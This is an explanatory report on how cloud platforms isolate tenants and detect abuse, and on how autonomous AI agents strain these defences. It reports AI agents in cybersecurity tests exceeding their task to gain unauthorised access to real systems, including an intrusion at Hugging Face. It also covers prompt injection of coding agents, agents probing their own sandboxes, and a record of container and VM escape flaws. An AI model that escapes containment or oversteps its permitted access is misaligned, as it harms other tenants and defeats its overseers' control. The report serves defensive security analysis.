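# Isolation and abuse detection in shared clouds when the attacker is an autonomous AI agent

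## How cloud platforms keep customers apart on shared machines

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. The provider owns the machines, and customers upload programs and pay for the time those programs run. Most platforms are multi-tenant, meaning they serve several customers, or tenants, from the same hardware or management software. Tenants are strangers to one another, so the provider separates them with isolation boundaries, which are mechanisms meant to stop one tenant's code from reading or changing anything outside its own environment. The provider also uses abuse detection to look for accounts that attack others and shut them down.

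Both defences developed in response to human attackers. An autonomous AI agent is a language model that uses tools to plan and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. It works fast, does not tire and can run in many copies. How well the defences hold against it depends a good deal on the details of how they work. This section starts with the boundaries between customers because abuse detection only has time to work while those boundaries hold.

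### Why providers share machines, and where

Cloud platforms put customers on shared machines mainly to cut costs. Many providers use Kubernetes, an open-source system, to run programs across groups of machines called clusters. According to its guide *Multi-tenancy*, sharing a cluster saves money and simplifies administration. Sharing saves even more with GPUs, the expensive chips that do most AI computation. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes small speech models that need about 10 gigabytes of memory but occupy a whole GPU, because the scheduler normally assigns only whole GPUs. Such a GPU is often only 0 to 10% busy. In NVIDIA's test of a voice assistant, engineers moved two speech models onto one GPU, which freed another for different work.

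Customers see the least of the machine when they use a serverless GPU service. They submit code, and the service finds a computer with a free GPU, starts the code within seconds and charges only for the resources the code uses.

A shared container host is a machine, usually one of many in a cluster, that runs packaged programs from several tenants. The tenants may be teams in one company, who partly trust each other, or customers of a software vendor, who never learn that the cluster exists. In *Tenant Isolation*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) adds a third case, in which outsiders send their own programs directly to the cluster, and tells operators to assume that these tenants run untrusted code.

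Hosted notebooks are browser pages where a user types code in small blocks and sees the result under each, while the code runs on the provider's machine. The product is meant to run whatever the user types, so the provider has no code to review beforehand. Notebooks also sit idle much of the time, which tempts providers to put many of them on one machine. Rafay's *Demystifying Fractional GPUs in Kubernetes*, a vendor's guide, lists notebooks as a typical use for a form of GPU sharing that it rates as weakly isolated.

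### The boundaries, from weakest to strongest

Most of these boundaries depend on the kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. To open a file or send a packet, a program must make a system call to the kernel. Linux has hundreds of system calls, and a bug in the code behind any one of them may let a program take over the kernel. In an escape, an attacker inside an isolated environment gains access to another tenant or to the host, the physical or virtual machine on which tenants' environments run.

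A cloud platform could run two tenants' programs as ordinary processes under separate user names. The kernel would keep their memory apart and check file permissions, but the programs would share nearly everything else, including the file system, the network addresses and the list of running programs. A careless file permission could expose a tenant's data without any attack on the kernel, and a kernel bug could expose the whole machine. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a 2016 Linux flaw, since fixed, in which badly timed operations gave an ordinary program control of system memory.

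A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. Namespaces give the group its own process list, file tree and network interfaces, so it doesn't see those of other tenants. Control groups limit its processor time and memory, and filters block system calls that the program should not need. But containers still use the host's kernel, which has to enforce these restrictions on programs that may be attacking it. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox started at Google, describe such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise".

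Filters offer limited protection on a platform open to anybody, because a tight filter requires knowing in advance which calls a program makes, and a provider that accepts any program has to allow most of them. A single failure in the kernel, the configuration, or the container runtime is therefore enough for an escape. The runtime is the software that sets containers up, and according to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, it often runs as a privileged user on the host.

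gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the tenant and the host. The Sentry runs as an unprivileged user-space program and reimplements the Linux system calls in Go, a language that rules out most memory errors. When a program inside the sandbox requests its own process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and returns it without involving the host's kernel. Other requests do require calls to the host, but the Sentry makes those itself, from a short permitted list, and never passes the tenant's call through. A slightly more trusted companion process handles requests that the Sentry's restrictions prevent it from serving.

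The tenant still shares the host's kernel, but indirectly. gVisor's own developers argue that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the Linux kernel to escape, and that the two share no code. Their argument holds best for the default setup, because operators can loosen the outer layer with optional modes, some of which let the Sentry open files or network connections on the host directly.

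A **microVM**, like any virtual machine, gives the tenant its own kernel and uses features of the processor to confine that kernel. An attacker gains little by taking over the guest kernel. On Google's service, for instance, a tenant may have full administrator rights inside a microVM but none on the host. Tenants still share the hardware, the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) and the virtual machine monitor, a program that sets up each machine and imitates its disks and network cards. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the monitor.

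A microVM keeps the monitor's code small. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), Firecracker, the monitor that Amazon built for its Lambda service, has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a common general-purpose monitor. Amazon's engineers left out USB, displays, sound and the traditional start-up firmware because short-lived cloud programs don't need them. A microVM also starts quickly enough for each customer program to get its own virtual machine.

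**Full virtual machines.** These work in the same way but imitate a whole computer and can run almost any operating system. AWS's *Firecracker* reports that Lambda first gave each customer dedicated virtual machines, which met the company's security goals but required some awkward trade-offs behind the scenes. A full virtual machine is not obviously the stronger of the two. Escaping it also requires a flaw in the hypervisor or the monitor, and a general-purpose monitor has far more code that could contain one. gVisor's developers, who have a rival product, warn against assuming that virtualisation hardware alone makes a system safer. They think a great deal depends on what the host exposes to the guest.

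**Dedicated hosts.** The provider can also stop tenants from sharing machines. In the milder version, a cluster's operator reserves certain hosts for one tenant, so an attacker who escapes a container there finds only that tenant's other containers. However, the same software still manages all the hosts, and Kubernetes' maintainers rate the risk of disclosure as only "slightly lower" because a skilled attacker could use the host's own permissions to reach other hosts. The stricter version gives each tenant a separate cluster, on separate physical machines if necessary. An attacker can then reach another tenant only if the provider's own management systems or network fail. According to AWS, the drawbacks are that the customer or vendor has to pay for the management of every cluster, and that one cluster can't use another's idle capacity.

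Side channels leak information through shared hardware, for example through timing. Only separate physical hardware addresses them, because every software boundary leaves tenants on the same processor. gVisor's developers say it does not stop side-channel attacks, and they leave that defence to the host's kernel and the hardware.

Cloud platforms nest these boundaries. A cluster's host is often a virtual machine with containers or gVisor sandboxes inside it. If that virtual machine serves one customer, a container escape harms only that customer. If a platform rents the virtual machine and runs many customers' containers in it, only the weaker inner boundary separates those customers from each other.

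### Sharing a GPU

Methods for dividing a CPU among tenants do not carry over to GPUs. Traditionally, each GPU is assigned whole to a single workload. In its guidance for Azure's container service, Microsoft says this approach is simple and provides strong isolation, but lists underuse as a drawback.

Time-slicing lets several workloads take turns on one GPU and works on almost any NVIDIA model. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that these workloads have no memory or fault isolation from each other, so one that exhausts the memory can crash the others. A related method, Multi-Process Service, runs several programs on the GPU at the same time. Recent versions give each program its own memory addresses, but NVIDIA notes that a fatal error in one program can still force a reset that affects the others.

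Hardware partitioning, which NVIDIA sells as Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), divides one chip into several smaller ones, each with its own memory, cache and computing cores. NVIDIA and Microsoft recommend it over time-slicing for production, but the division is not quite complete. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) examined the GH200, a module that joins an NVIDIA GPU to an Arm processor, and found that information leaked between partitions through their shared driver and the shared pool of counters that track memory use. NVIDIA told them that it does not regard this as a security issue, since the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the company's high-speed connection between chips. The researchers answer that their attack does not need a shared link. Tenants can still share hardware even when each virtual machine has a whole GPU. In the set-up that *NVBleed*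 (2025) describes, two tenants' GPUs remain physically joined by an NVLink connection that neither is using.

The GPU driver matters more for escapes. Programs send work to the GPU through this driver, and *GPUBreach* (2026) explains that its main part runs in the host's privileged mode, where it allocates GPU memory and keeps processes apart on the device. A tenant's program in a container has to call the driver constantly through ioctl, a catch-all system call for devices that gVisor's developers single out as very hard to filter safely. So a container with a GPU can reach a large body of privileged code that a container without one cannot, and a flaw in that code can let an attacker take over the host.

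The stronger boundaries give only partial protection when tenants use GPUs. Google Cloud says that gVisor does not mitigate all vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's driver, although it still protects against flaws in Linux itself, and tells customers not to combine the gVisor sandbox with GPU time-sharing. Google Cloud's microVMs, which would otherwise be the strongest boundary it offers, do not support GPUs. Assigning a whole GPU to a virtual machine avoids the problem, because the driver then runs in the tenant's own guest kernel, and exploiting a flaw in it only gives the tenant control of a virtual machine they already control. However, the tenant must then pay for the entire GPU instead of a share of it.

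### The control plane

The control plane sits above the hosts and consists of the software and credentials that create, schedule and manage tenants' environments. It determines where each program runs, which storage the program can open and which passwords it receives. Each host runs a small program that carries out instructions from the control plane and holds a credential for connecting to it.

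An attacker who takes over one host can reach the tenants on it at that moment, while an attacker with a credential that carries wide rights over the control plane can reach tenants on every host. The second attacker does not need to break any isolation boundary, because the control plane carries out what looks like a valid request. Kubernetes' maintainers call authorisation the most important kind of isolation for the control plane, because tenants who can alter one another's settings can switch off every other protection.

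According to AWS, an intruder on a host can collect all the secrets and storage volumes mounted there and impersonate the program that communicates with the control plane. AWS therefore regards only the whole cluster as a strong security boundary. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* summarises OpenAI's report on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the summary, AI agents went from running code in a single container environment to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours, extracting credentials along the way.

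### One job, from upload to deletion

A job on Modal, a serverless GPU service, shows how these parts fit together. The customer writes a Python program and, in the same file, describes the environment it needs. Modal's documentation (*llms-full.txt*) calls this environment an image, which is typically a basic Linux system plus a list of software packages. The customer's computer sends the program and the description to Modal over an encrypted connection. At this stage the job relies on the login system to tie the request to the right account.

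Modal then builds the image. A build step can run shell commands or a Python function, with a GPU and passwords if the customer requests them, so the customer's code can run on the provider's machines before the job starts. The build therefore needs the same isolation as the job itself. Modal stores the finished image in layers and reuses any layer whose definition has not changed, so the job also depends on the storage system to keep one customer's private layers from another.

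When a request comes in, the control plane picks a machine with a suitable GPU. Modal's *Product updates* lists techniques that make this fast, including spare machines held ready, a file system that loads files only when the program needs them, and saved copies of processor and GPU memory from which a program can resume. The control plane also delivers the passwords the customer has stored for the job. A mistake at this stage could give one customer another's data before any sandbox is involved.

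When the program runs, Modal puts each container in its own sandbox, using methods such as gVisor or microVMs. The isolation boundary in the narrow sense operates at this stage. If the job uses a GPU, isolation also depends on the driver and on how the service shares the device. Network rules control egress, the traffic leaving the environment. Modal lets customers of its sandbox product restrict that traffic.

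After a program stops, Modal keeps different kinds of data for different lengths of time. It encrypts inputs and results in storage and deletes them within seven days. According to an earlier version of its security page, payloads up to 2 mebibytes sit in the same store as the service's metadata, and larger ones sit in separate object storage. Logs last one day on the cheapest plan and 30 days on the next. Saved memory from a function stays for 30 days, and images and storage volumes stay until the customer deletes them. Throughout this period, access rules and encryption keys in the control plane, rather than a sandbox, protect the data from intruders.

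### Three roles for an AI attacker

Agents make it harder to keep customers apart, even when nobody intends harm. In an April 2026 panel reported by Superuser, NVIDIA engineer Zvonko Kaiser said a conventional cloud program has a "static profile", meaning that its operators know which databases and services it contacts. An agent writes new code while it runs, installs packages, and may look for another way when something blocks it. How well each defence works depends on how the agent comes to attack the platform.

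In the first role, the agent is a criminal's tool. A person chooses the aim, opens or steals the account and takes the proceeds, while the agent supplies labour and perhaps skill that the person lacks. Providers already deal with hostile accounts controlled by people whom the threat of a ban or prosecution might deter, but the agent makes the attack faster.

In the second role, a model exceeds its task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and nobody had told them to attack that company. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of similar tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Cloud Native Now, a test environment had internet access by mistake, so the models did not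 escape, and they at first took the real systems for part of the exercise because they had been told there was no internet access. These figures don't give a rate of misbehaviour, because a model can reach real systems only in runs where a path is open. A much milder form seems to be common. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took harmless actions outside their instructions in up to 17.1% of cases. In this role the account belongs to a legitimate customer, perhaps a large one, so there is no criminal to deter.

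The third role is a customer's own agent misled by hostile input. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, document or code repository, and the agent reads and follows them. The software around the model can also fail, even when the model has not been misled. Rashidi confirmed two such flaws, both now repaired, in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One allowed a project's code to run before the user had agreed to trust the project, and the other allowed a malicious repository to extract data, including the user's access keys. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, competitors demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three coding agents on the target list.

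Here the attack runs inside the victim's account, with the victim's permissions. Even if every boundary between tenants holds, the victim still loses whatever the agent could reach. Modal makes customers responsible for much of this risk. They are supposed to run code written by language models only in Modal's sandboxes or restricted functions, limit that code's outbound network access, and keep passwords away from it.

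## What providers promise and what they take for granted

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under what they call shared responsibility. A published document specifies which layers the provider secures and which the customer secures. Modal's rules for code written by language models are part of such a scheme. Readers can also infer from these documents, and from a provider's designs and prices, what the provider relies on but does not promise.

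### Where each provider draws the line

According to AWS's *The Shared Responsibility Model*, the company runs everything under a Lambda program, from the buildings up to the operating system and the application platform. Customers secure their own code and set its access rights. The boundary between customers is therefore entirely AWS's job. AWS says it gives every Lambda environment its own Firecracker microVM and never shares one between accounts. According to Amazon Science, when the service began in 2014, its engineers rejected containers, which were faster and cheaper, because they did not isolate customers strongly enough.

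This promise protects accounts, and one account may serve thousands of people. A software company's users can share a single Lambda environment if the company chooses the mode that handles several requests at once. In June, AWS launched Lambda MicroVMs, which let a customer give each user or job its own machine, and it markets them for untrusted and AI-generated code (AWS, 2026).

Modal leaves more to the customer. It patches the platform, while customers patch their own images and code. Customers also decide which endpoints (addresses where outsiders can call a program) to expose and how to verify callers. Those who run untrusted code are supposed to add time and resource limits themselves. This division of responsibility matters for the July 2026 intrusion, which also involved Modal.

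| Service | Boundary | GPU arrangement | Network default | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Lambda | A Firecracker microVM for each environment | Firecracker's 2020 design had no PCI bus, the usual connection for a GPU | Environments sit in isolated private networks | Own code and access rights |
| Google Cloud's GKE Sandbox | gVisor | Allowed, but Google advises against combining it with time-sharing | Kubernetes lets all workloads in a cluster contact one another | Choice of sandbox, network rules |
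| Modal | gVisor or a microVM for each container | GPUs for rent; the security page does not cover sharing | The security page gives no default; customers can restrict traffic | Endpoints, egress limits for untrusted code, passwords, own images |
| Kubernetes without a sandbox | Containers on a shared kernel | The cluster's operator decides | Kubernetes lets all workloads in a cluster contact one another | The operator configures nearly everything |

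The network column needs careful reading because an isolated private network keeps strangers from connecting to a function but doesn't necessarily stop the function from contacting the internet. Kubernetes groups containers into units called pods, and by default any pod can send unencrypted traffic to any other until an operator writes a rule against it. The GPU column has the least detail, even though a sandbox gives the least protection at the GPU driver.

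Other hosts have also moved beyond plain containers. Northflank has adopted Firecracker, and Cloudflare's *Security model* (2026) describes isolating untrusted code in virtual machines. Modal's *Run untrusted code safely* says gVisor limits calls to the host to a list of about 68. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* describes microVMs as slow to start and wasteful of memory, whereas AWS advertises near-instant launches.

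*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that large AI providers typically use microVMs or gVisor. Much of the open-source software for running agents still depends on Docker, the standard container tool. A company that builds a service on such software may inherit a weaker isolation boundary than large cloud providers would accept.

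### Official advice on containers

Kubernetes' maintainers say that containers offer "a weaker isolation boundary" than virtual machines. Operators who assume a workload is malicious are usually advised to put each pod in a virtual machine or behind a user-space kernel such as gVisor.

Engineers disagree about which workloads need sandboxing. On the April 2026 panel that Superuser reported, Google's Janet Kuo said that an agent which only summarises text may be fine in an ordinary container, while one that runs generated code or uses the network needs strict sandboxing. NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser would sandbox every workload that an operator does not fully trust, and thinks full trust never exists. Kaiser pointed out that even a summariser is exposed to prompt injection. Kuo's distinction works for a company that knows what its own agents do, but a public platform rarely knows what its tenants'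 agents do, so Kaiser's rule suits it better.

NVIDIA's own guidance is close to Kaiser's position. NVIDIA recommends virtualisation to separate an agent sandbox's kernel from the host's. Its *Workload Isolation* rules out shared Kubernetes clusters wherever tenants can send commands to the control plane. It rates bare metal, in which a tenant rents a whole physical machine, as the best isolation between hosts.

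Governments have favoured hypervisors for years. *Cloud Security Guidance* (2014), from CESG, the British agency that then advised on information security, described a hypervisor as the typical means of separating customers. It expressed more confidence in separation that used hardware virtualisation and assured products. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) still tells tenants to use the provider's hypervisor instead of a web server that hosts several customers' sites. GCSB's *Public Cloud Security Concepts*, part of New Zealand's security manual, takes isolation for granted, including "strict isolation between customer instances" among the features of the public clouds it covers.

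The newest British advice concerns AI agents. On 20 August 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim recommendations, which formal guidance will replace, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency wants agents to run in sandboxes at all times, with network access denied by default where possible. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists its four levels of network restriction:

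1. unrestricted internet access
2. an approved list of destinations
3. access only to the AI model's own service
4. no external access, with the model inside the sandbox

Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a similar scale for computing, from running an agent alongside other workloads with no isolation to running it on dedicated hardware. The NCSC also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in their own sandbox, so it advises using several layers of isolation and checking the configuration regularly.

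The agency wrote this for organisations that run agents and want to contain them. A cloud provider hosting a stranger's agent cannot choose the agent's instructions, limit its autonomy or appoint someone to supervise it. The provider can still control the sandbox and the network, and can shut the agent down.

### The five assumptions

For these defences to work, several things have to be true that no provider guarantees. They can be put as five assumptions:

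1. A working escape is so rare and costly that few tenants will ever have one.
2. Providers patch hosts before attackers can use a disclosed flaw.
3. Reaching co-residence with a chosen victim (running on the same physical machine) and reading something useful takes more effort than attackers will spend.
4. Abuse looks different from ordinary use, and providers stop it before it does serious harm.
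5. An account costs its holder something and leads to a person who can be deterred.

On **assumption 1**, providers have described how strong the boundary is but not how likely an escape is. The design goal of gVisor (2019) was to run untrusted containers without harming the host. The claim that escapes are rare is an inference, best supported by how densely Amazon packs its servers. One server can run thousands of Firecracker microVMs at once, and Amazon probably wouldn't put so many customers' workloads together if it expected any of them to escape.

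This was a sensible bet against human attackers. Finding a new flaw in a small, carefully written monitor takes rare expertise. Anyone who finds one also has reason to save it for a valuable target, since every use gives defenders a chance to notice and repair it. An agent makes attempts much cheaper. In Marchand and colleagues' tests of AI models against containers, many attempts cost about $1 each. The researchers had put known weaknesses in those containers, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of a new escape from a microVM.

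Modal, at least, gives specific figures for **Assumption 2**. It promises to fix critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours, high-severity ones within a week, medium ones within a month and low ones within three months, counting from when a fix becomes available. The patch window, which runs from the disclosure of a flaw to its repair on a given host, can therefore be longer than the deadline if the flaw is disclosed before a fix is available. Modal also sets the severity, and so the deadline, partly by its own view of the impact.

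Modal does not claim that attackers need longer than this. A human attacker has to notice the fix, work out what it repaired, write a working exploit and find an unpatched host. One day leaves little time for all that, but a week leaves much more and was probably the weaker part of the commitment even before AI agents.

For **assumption 3**, the written promises cover only a related problem. AWS scrubs memory before giving it to a new environment, so a tenant should not find a previous tenant's data there. But scrubbing does not protect microVMs from each other when they run on the same processor at the same time, which is the situation that side-channel attacks exploit. Modal's security page does not mention co-residence or side channels.

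The assumption therefore rests on how serverless platforms work. The provider chooses which machine runs a program, and the victim's program may finish within seconds. An attacker would have to keep launching copies of its own program, test whether each had landed on the victim's machine, and then extract a secret from noisy measurements. Most criminals would rather trick an employee into giving up a password. Amazon's servers are dense enough to give an attacker thousands of possible neighbours, but that mainly helps an attacker who will accept any victim. Kaiser conceded on the panel that even containers inside lightweight virtual machines leave other tenants a possible way to read memory, and recommended hardware that encrypts memory while programs use it.

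**Assumption 4** has less written support. Modal says it continuously monitors its platform's logs and metrics, but that commitment does not include a definition of abuse. Modal also requires security researchers who test the platform with permission to work in an account space whose name ends in a set marker and their username, probably because authorised testing and a real attack can look alike in the logs.

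The rest is inferred from how the product works. A service that accepts almost any program and starts it within seconds has little chance to inspect the code first, so it has to detect harm while the code runs. Human attackers have given it some time to do so. They reuse familiar tools, stop to think and sleep, and often need days to get from initial access to serious damage.

Prices give only modest support to the first half of **assumption 5**. AWS charges for Lambda MicroVMs by the second, plus storage while they are suspended, so a lightly used account costs little. The New Zealand manual describes public cloud as generally open to anyone over the internet, with automated set-up that customers manage themselves. This means no one at the provider has to meet the customer.

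The assumption that each account leads to a person who can be deterred rests on billing, because a payment can usually be traced to someone. This was reasonable for ordinary criminals, since a person who loses an account has to open another by hand and may fear prosecution, though it was less so for those with stolen cards. The assumption works poorly when an AI agent exceeds its task inside a legitimate customer's account, because punishing the customer afterwards doesn't stop the agent during the run.

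### Providers that already expect hostile tenants

Providers designed their boundaries for malicious customers long before AI agents existed. AWS's *Principle 3*, written for Britain's health service, repeats the requirement that a malicious or compromised user must not affect anybody else. Smaller companies also plan for malicious customers. The container host bunny.net explains in *Sandboxing* that it uses gVisor because a malicious deployment could break out of an ordinary container.

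The objection holds against assumption 1 for ordinary containers. Careful providers do not assume that escapes from those are rare, which is why they added stronger isolation such as gVisor or a microVM. But they then have to assume that escapes from the stronger layer are rare. Expecting tenants to be hostile does not tell a provider how many of them are able to escape. If agents make the necessary skill common, a design that allowed for a few expert attackers may face a great many.

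The objection is partly right about assumption 2. Modal's 24-hour deadline shows that it takes quick attackers seriously, but hostile tenants can still exploit a flaw until it is repaired. The objection is right about assumption 3 only for customers who rent separate hardware.

It fails on assumptions 4 and 5. An isolation boundary protects a tenant's neighbours and the host. A tenant who attacks an outside company over the internet does not have to cross that boundary, so even a perfect microVM would not stop the attack. The remaining defences are egress limits, abuse detection and any deterrence the account provides.

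### Whether the described boundary is the one running

All of this assumes that the providers' documents are accurate. AWS says that the details of how it separates customers are in its SOC 2 reports, which are outside auditors' reports on a company's controls. Customers can read them only under a nondisclosure agreement, so the public cannot check the evidence for what AWS promises. Modal says it isolates containers with "primitives like gVisor or microVMs", but a customer cannot tell from that phrase which one isolates a particular job.

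A correct configuration can also go unenforced. Kubernetes relies on an add-on to enforce network rules, and if the installed add-on does not support them, the rules have no effect. An auditor who read only the rules would conclude that the network was closed. Something similar happened in the Anthropic tests, where the models' instructions ruled out internet access but the network allowed it.

Testing the running system gives better evidence. Modal runs programs that continuously check isolation inside its platform and hires outside firms to attack its software. The health-service guidance tells customers to run their own penetration tests. Such tests can catch a missing or misconfigured boundary, but they will probably miss a flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

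Kaiser wants proof that does not depend on the provider's word. When a provider vouches for closed software, Kaiser asked, "how do you know what's really happening inside?" Kaiser proposes attestation, in which a machine produces cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. The software would also have to be open source, with reproducible builds, so that outsiders could match the evidence to code they had read. Kaiser would require such evidence for the hardware, the workload, the logs and the supply chain, because the proof fails if any one of them lacks it.

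## The record of escapes found by human researchers

Outsiders seldom get the proof that Kaiser wants, but they do hear when a boundary has failed. A researcher who finds a way out of an isolated environment normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers, waits for a repair and then publishes. The flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and usually a severity score out of 10. Google's kvmCTF contest offers researchers up to $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems*.

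These disclosures cover containers, microVMs and full virtual machines. They are the best public test of assumption 1, that a working escape is rare and costly, and of assumption 2, that providers patch hosts before attackers can use a disclosed flaw.

### Container runtimes

Docker and most Kubernetes clusters use an open-source runtime called runc, and a flaw in it can give a container control of the host. In early 2019 Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski found CVE-2019-5736, which let a malicious container take over runc, and then the host and every other container on it. In January 2024 Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk disclosed CVE-2024-21626, in which runc left open a way to the host's files. Three more runc flaws followed in November 2025. Each time, the maintainers released a fix with the disclosure, and none of the announcements reported attacks.

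AWS says in its bulletin on the newest three, *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), that it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and does not use them to keep customers apart. It still had to replace runc wherever customers run their own containers. New tasks on Fargate, its managed container service, got the repaired version from 5 November, the day of the bulletin. Hosted notebooks on SageMaker, its machine-learning platform, got it only if the customer created or restarted them after 17 November, and some other parts of SageMaker did not get it until 25 November. By AWS's account, the delay exposed a customer's workloads only to that customer's other workloads.

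The 2019 flaw mattered most in 2021, when Yuval Avrahami, then at Palo Alto Networks, used it to escape from a container in Azure Container Instances. This Microsoft service runs customers' containers on clusters the customers never see, and it was still using a version of runc from 2016. The escape alone gained him little, because Microsoft gave each customer a separate virtual machine as a host. But the cluster's management software could send those hosts a credential with rights over the whole cluster, which he could have used to run commands in other customers' containers and read their secrets.

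Palo Alto Networks named the attack Azurescape. Microsoft fixed the service, said it had found no unauthorised access to customer data, and advised customers who might have been exposed to replace their passwords and keys. The case supports the Kubernetes maintainers' doubts about reserved hosts, which protect tenants only as long as the software managing the hosts does. It is also the worst result in the record for assumption 2, because one of the world's largest providers left a well-known escape open for more than two years. Microsoft's practices may have changed since 2021.

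### Access between customers of AI services

AI hosting companies adopted the same design, using containers as the main boundary between customers. Wiz, which sells cloud security products and so has a commercial interest in alarming results, published its findings on three of these companies in 2024.

At Hugging Face, Wiz's researchers uploaded a model that ran their code when the hosted service loaded it. They then obtained the host's credentials, which could have given them access to other customers' private models. At Replicate, they submitted their own container and used the internal network to reach a shared queue, where they could have read or altered other customers' prompts and results. At SAP AI Core, they started with an ordinary training job and gained administrator rights over the cluster and access to customers' files and cloud credentials. SAP received the report in January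 2024 and finished its fixes in May. Hugging Face and Replicate also fixed their services, and there are no reports that attackers used any of these routes.

The researchers relied on loose network rules and on credentials with too many rights, both of which lie outside the container. They did not need a new kernel or hypervisor flaw at any of the three.

Large providers make related mistakes in their control planes. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for 2026 include a critical flaw in Colab Enterprise (a hosted notebook service) and two related products. The flaw let a logged-in attacker take over another tenant's code repository. Firebase Studio let users download other tenants' source code, and App Engine leaked other tenants' request logs. Google fixed all of these flaws on its own side. Permission errors like these can expose a neighbour's data just as an escape would, and they are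 probably much easier to use. A count of escapes therefore understates how often the separation between customers fails.

### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is the standard software for giving a container access to a GPU. Researchers at Wiz noticed that AI services often ran several customers' containers on one GPU, and they set out to learn whether the shared chip could leak one customer's models or prompts to another. They dropped that project and turned to the toolkit when they saw how much it exposed. Parts of it run on the host with high privileges and act on information from the container image, which on an AI service may come from any customer.

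Wiz's first finding, CVE-2024-0132, is rated critical. It affects NVIDIA's container toolkit up to version 1.16.1 and the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster, up to version 24.6.1. Systems that attach GPUs through the newer Container Device Interface are not affected. An attacker could use a malicious image to read the host's whole file system and then take full control of the host. Wiz argued that on an AI service, the attacker could then use the host's secrets to attack the control plane and reach customers on other machines. Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fixed version 25 days later.

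Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a second escape, CVE-2025-23266, rated 9.0 for severity. It affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 (those before 1.17.5 only in one operating mode) and GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.1. A privileged helper on the host trusted settings that came with the container image, so a malicious image could gain full control. Wiz reported the flaw through the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025. NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July, and Wiz published full details two days after that. The attack was only a few lines long, so using it took almost none of the expertise needed to find the flaw. An operator who patched weekly could easily have still been exposed when Wiz published the details.

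Wiz estimated that CVE-2024-0132 affected more than 35% of cloud environments. That figure measures how widely organisations had installed the vulnerable software, not how often strangers shared a host that ran it. A company that runs only its own images on its own GPUs counts towards the 35%, although an attacker would first have to trick it into running a hostile image. Wiz also sells a tool for finding vulnerable copies, so it benefits from a broad measure. NVIDIA confirmed and fixed both flaws, but nobody has published how many services let one paying customer attack another, which is the most important figure here.

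Wiz's own advice is to put at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation, around containers.

### Virtual machines in 2026

Each month from July to November 2026, the public learned of a different Linux kernel flaw that could expose a host to code inside a virtual machine. Four of the five were in KVM, the hypervisor that is built into Linux and that many clouds use.

The July flaw, Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), had been in KVM for 16 years. Hyunwoo Kim found it and demonstrated it in Google's contest as a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's maintainers. It affects hosts with Intel or AMD processors. According to Kim, a tenant who rents a single machine could crash the host and every other customer's machine on it, or take over the host and all its guests. The attack requires the host to allow nested virtualisation, which lets tenants run virtual machines inside their own.

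Google, one of the exposed providers, warned in its bulletin that any virtual machine on an Intel-based server that supports nesting was potentially at risk, whether or not its owner used the feature. Google repaired its hosts by live patching, which changes a running kernel without a restart, and saw no evidence of attacks. DigitalOcean and OVHcloud also had to repair their fleets. Microsoft's Azure runs on a different hypervisor, Hyper-V. AWS's hypervisor derives partly from KVM but differs enough that its exposure is hard to judge from outside.

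Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), another error in how KVM manages memory, followed in August. Google again patched its running hosts and saw no attacks. Operators without their own kernel engineers waited longer. TuxCare, a company that supplies live patches, listed patches for several major Linux versions as still in preparation in its support notice *Zapscape CVE-2026-64561 KVM guest escape*. The September flaw affected ARM64 processors and could let guests read and write host memory when nested virtualization was enabled, according to The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026).

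In November, Oren Yomtov of Terra Security reached much further into a live cloud. Yomtov found CVE-2026-99312, which let researchers read about 127 gigabytes of a DigitalOcean host's memory from a virtual machine they controlled. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' machines, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). The team tried writing to host memory only on its own server. The flaw affects AMD hosts with nested virtualization enabled, and many of the providers the researchers surveyed had left that feature off. The flaw dates from 2022, when developers fixed a different nesting flaw and missed a case.

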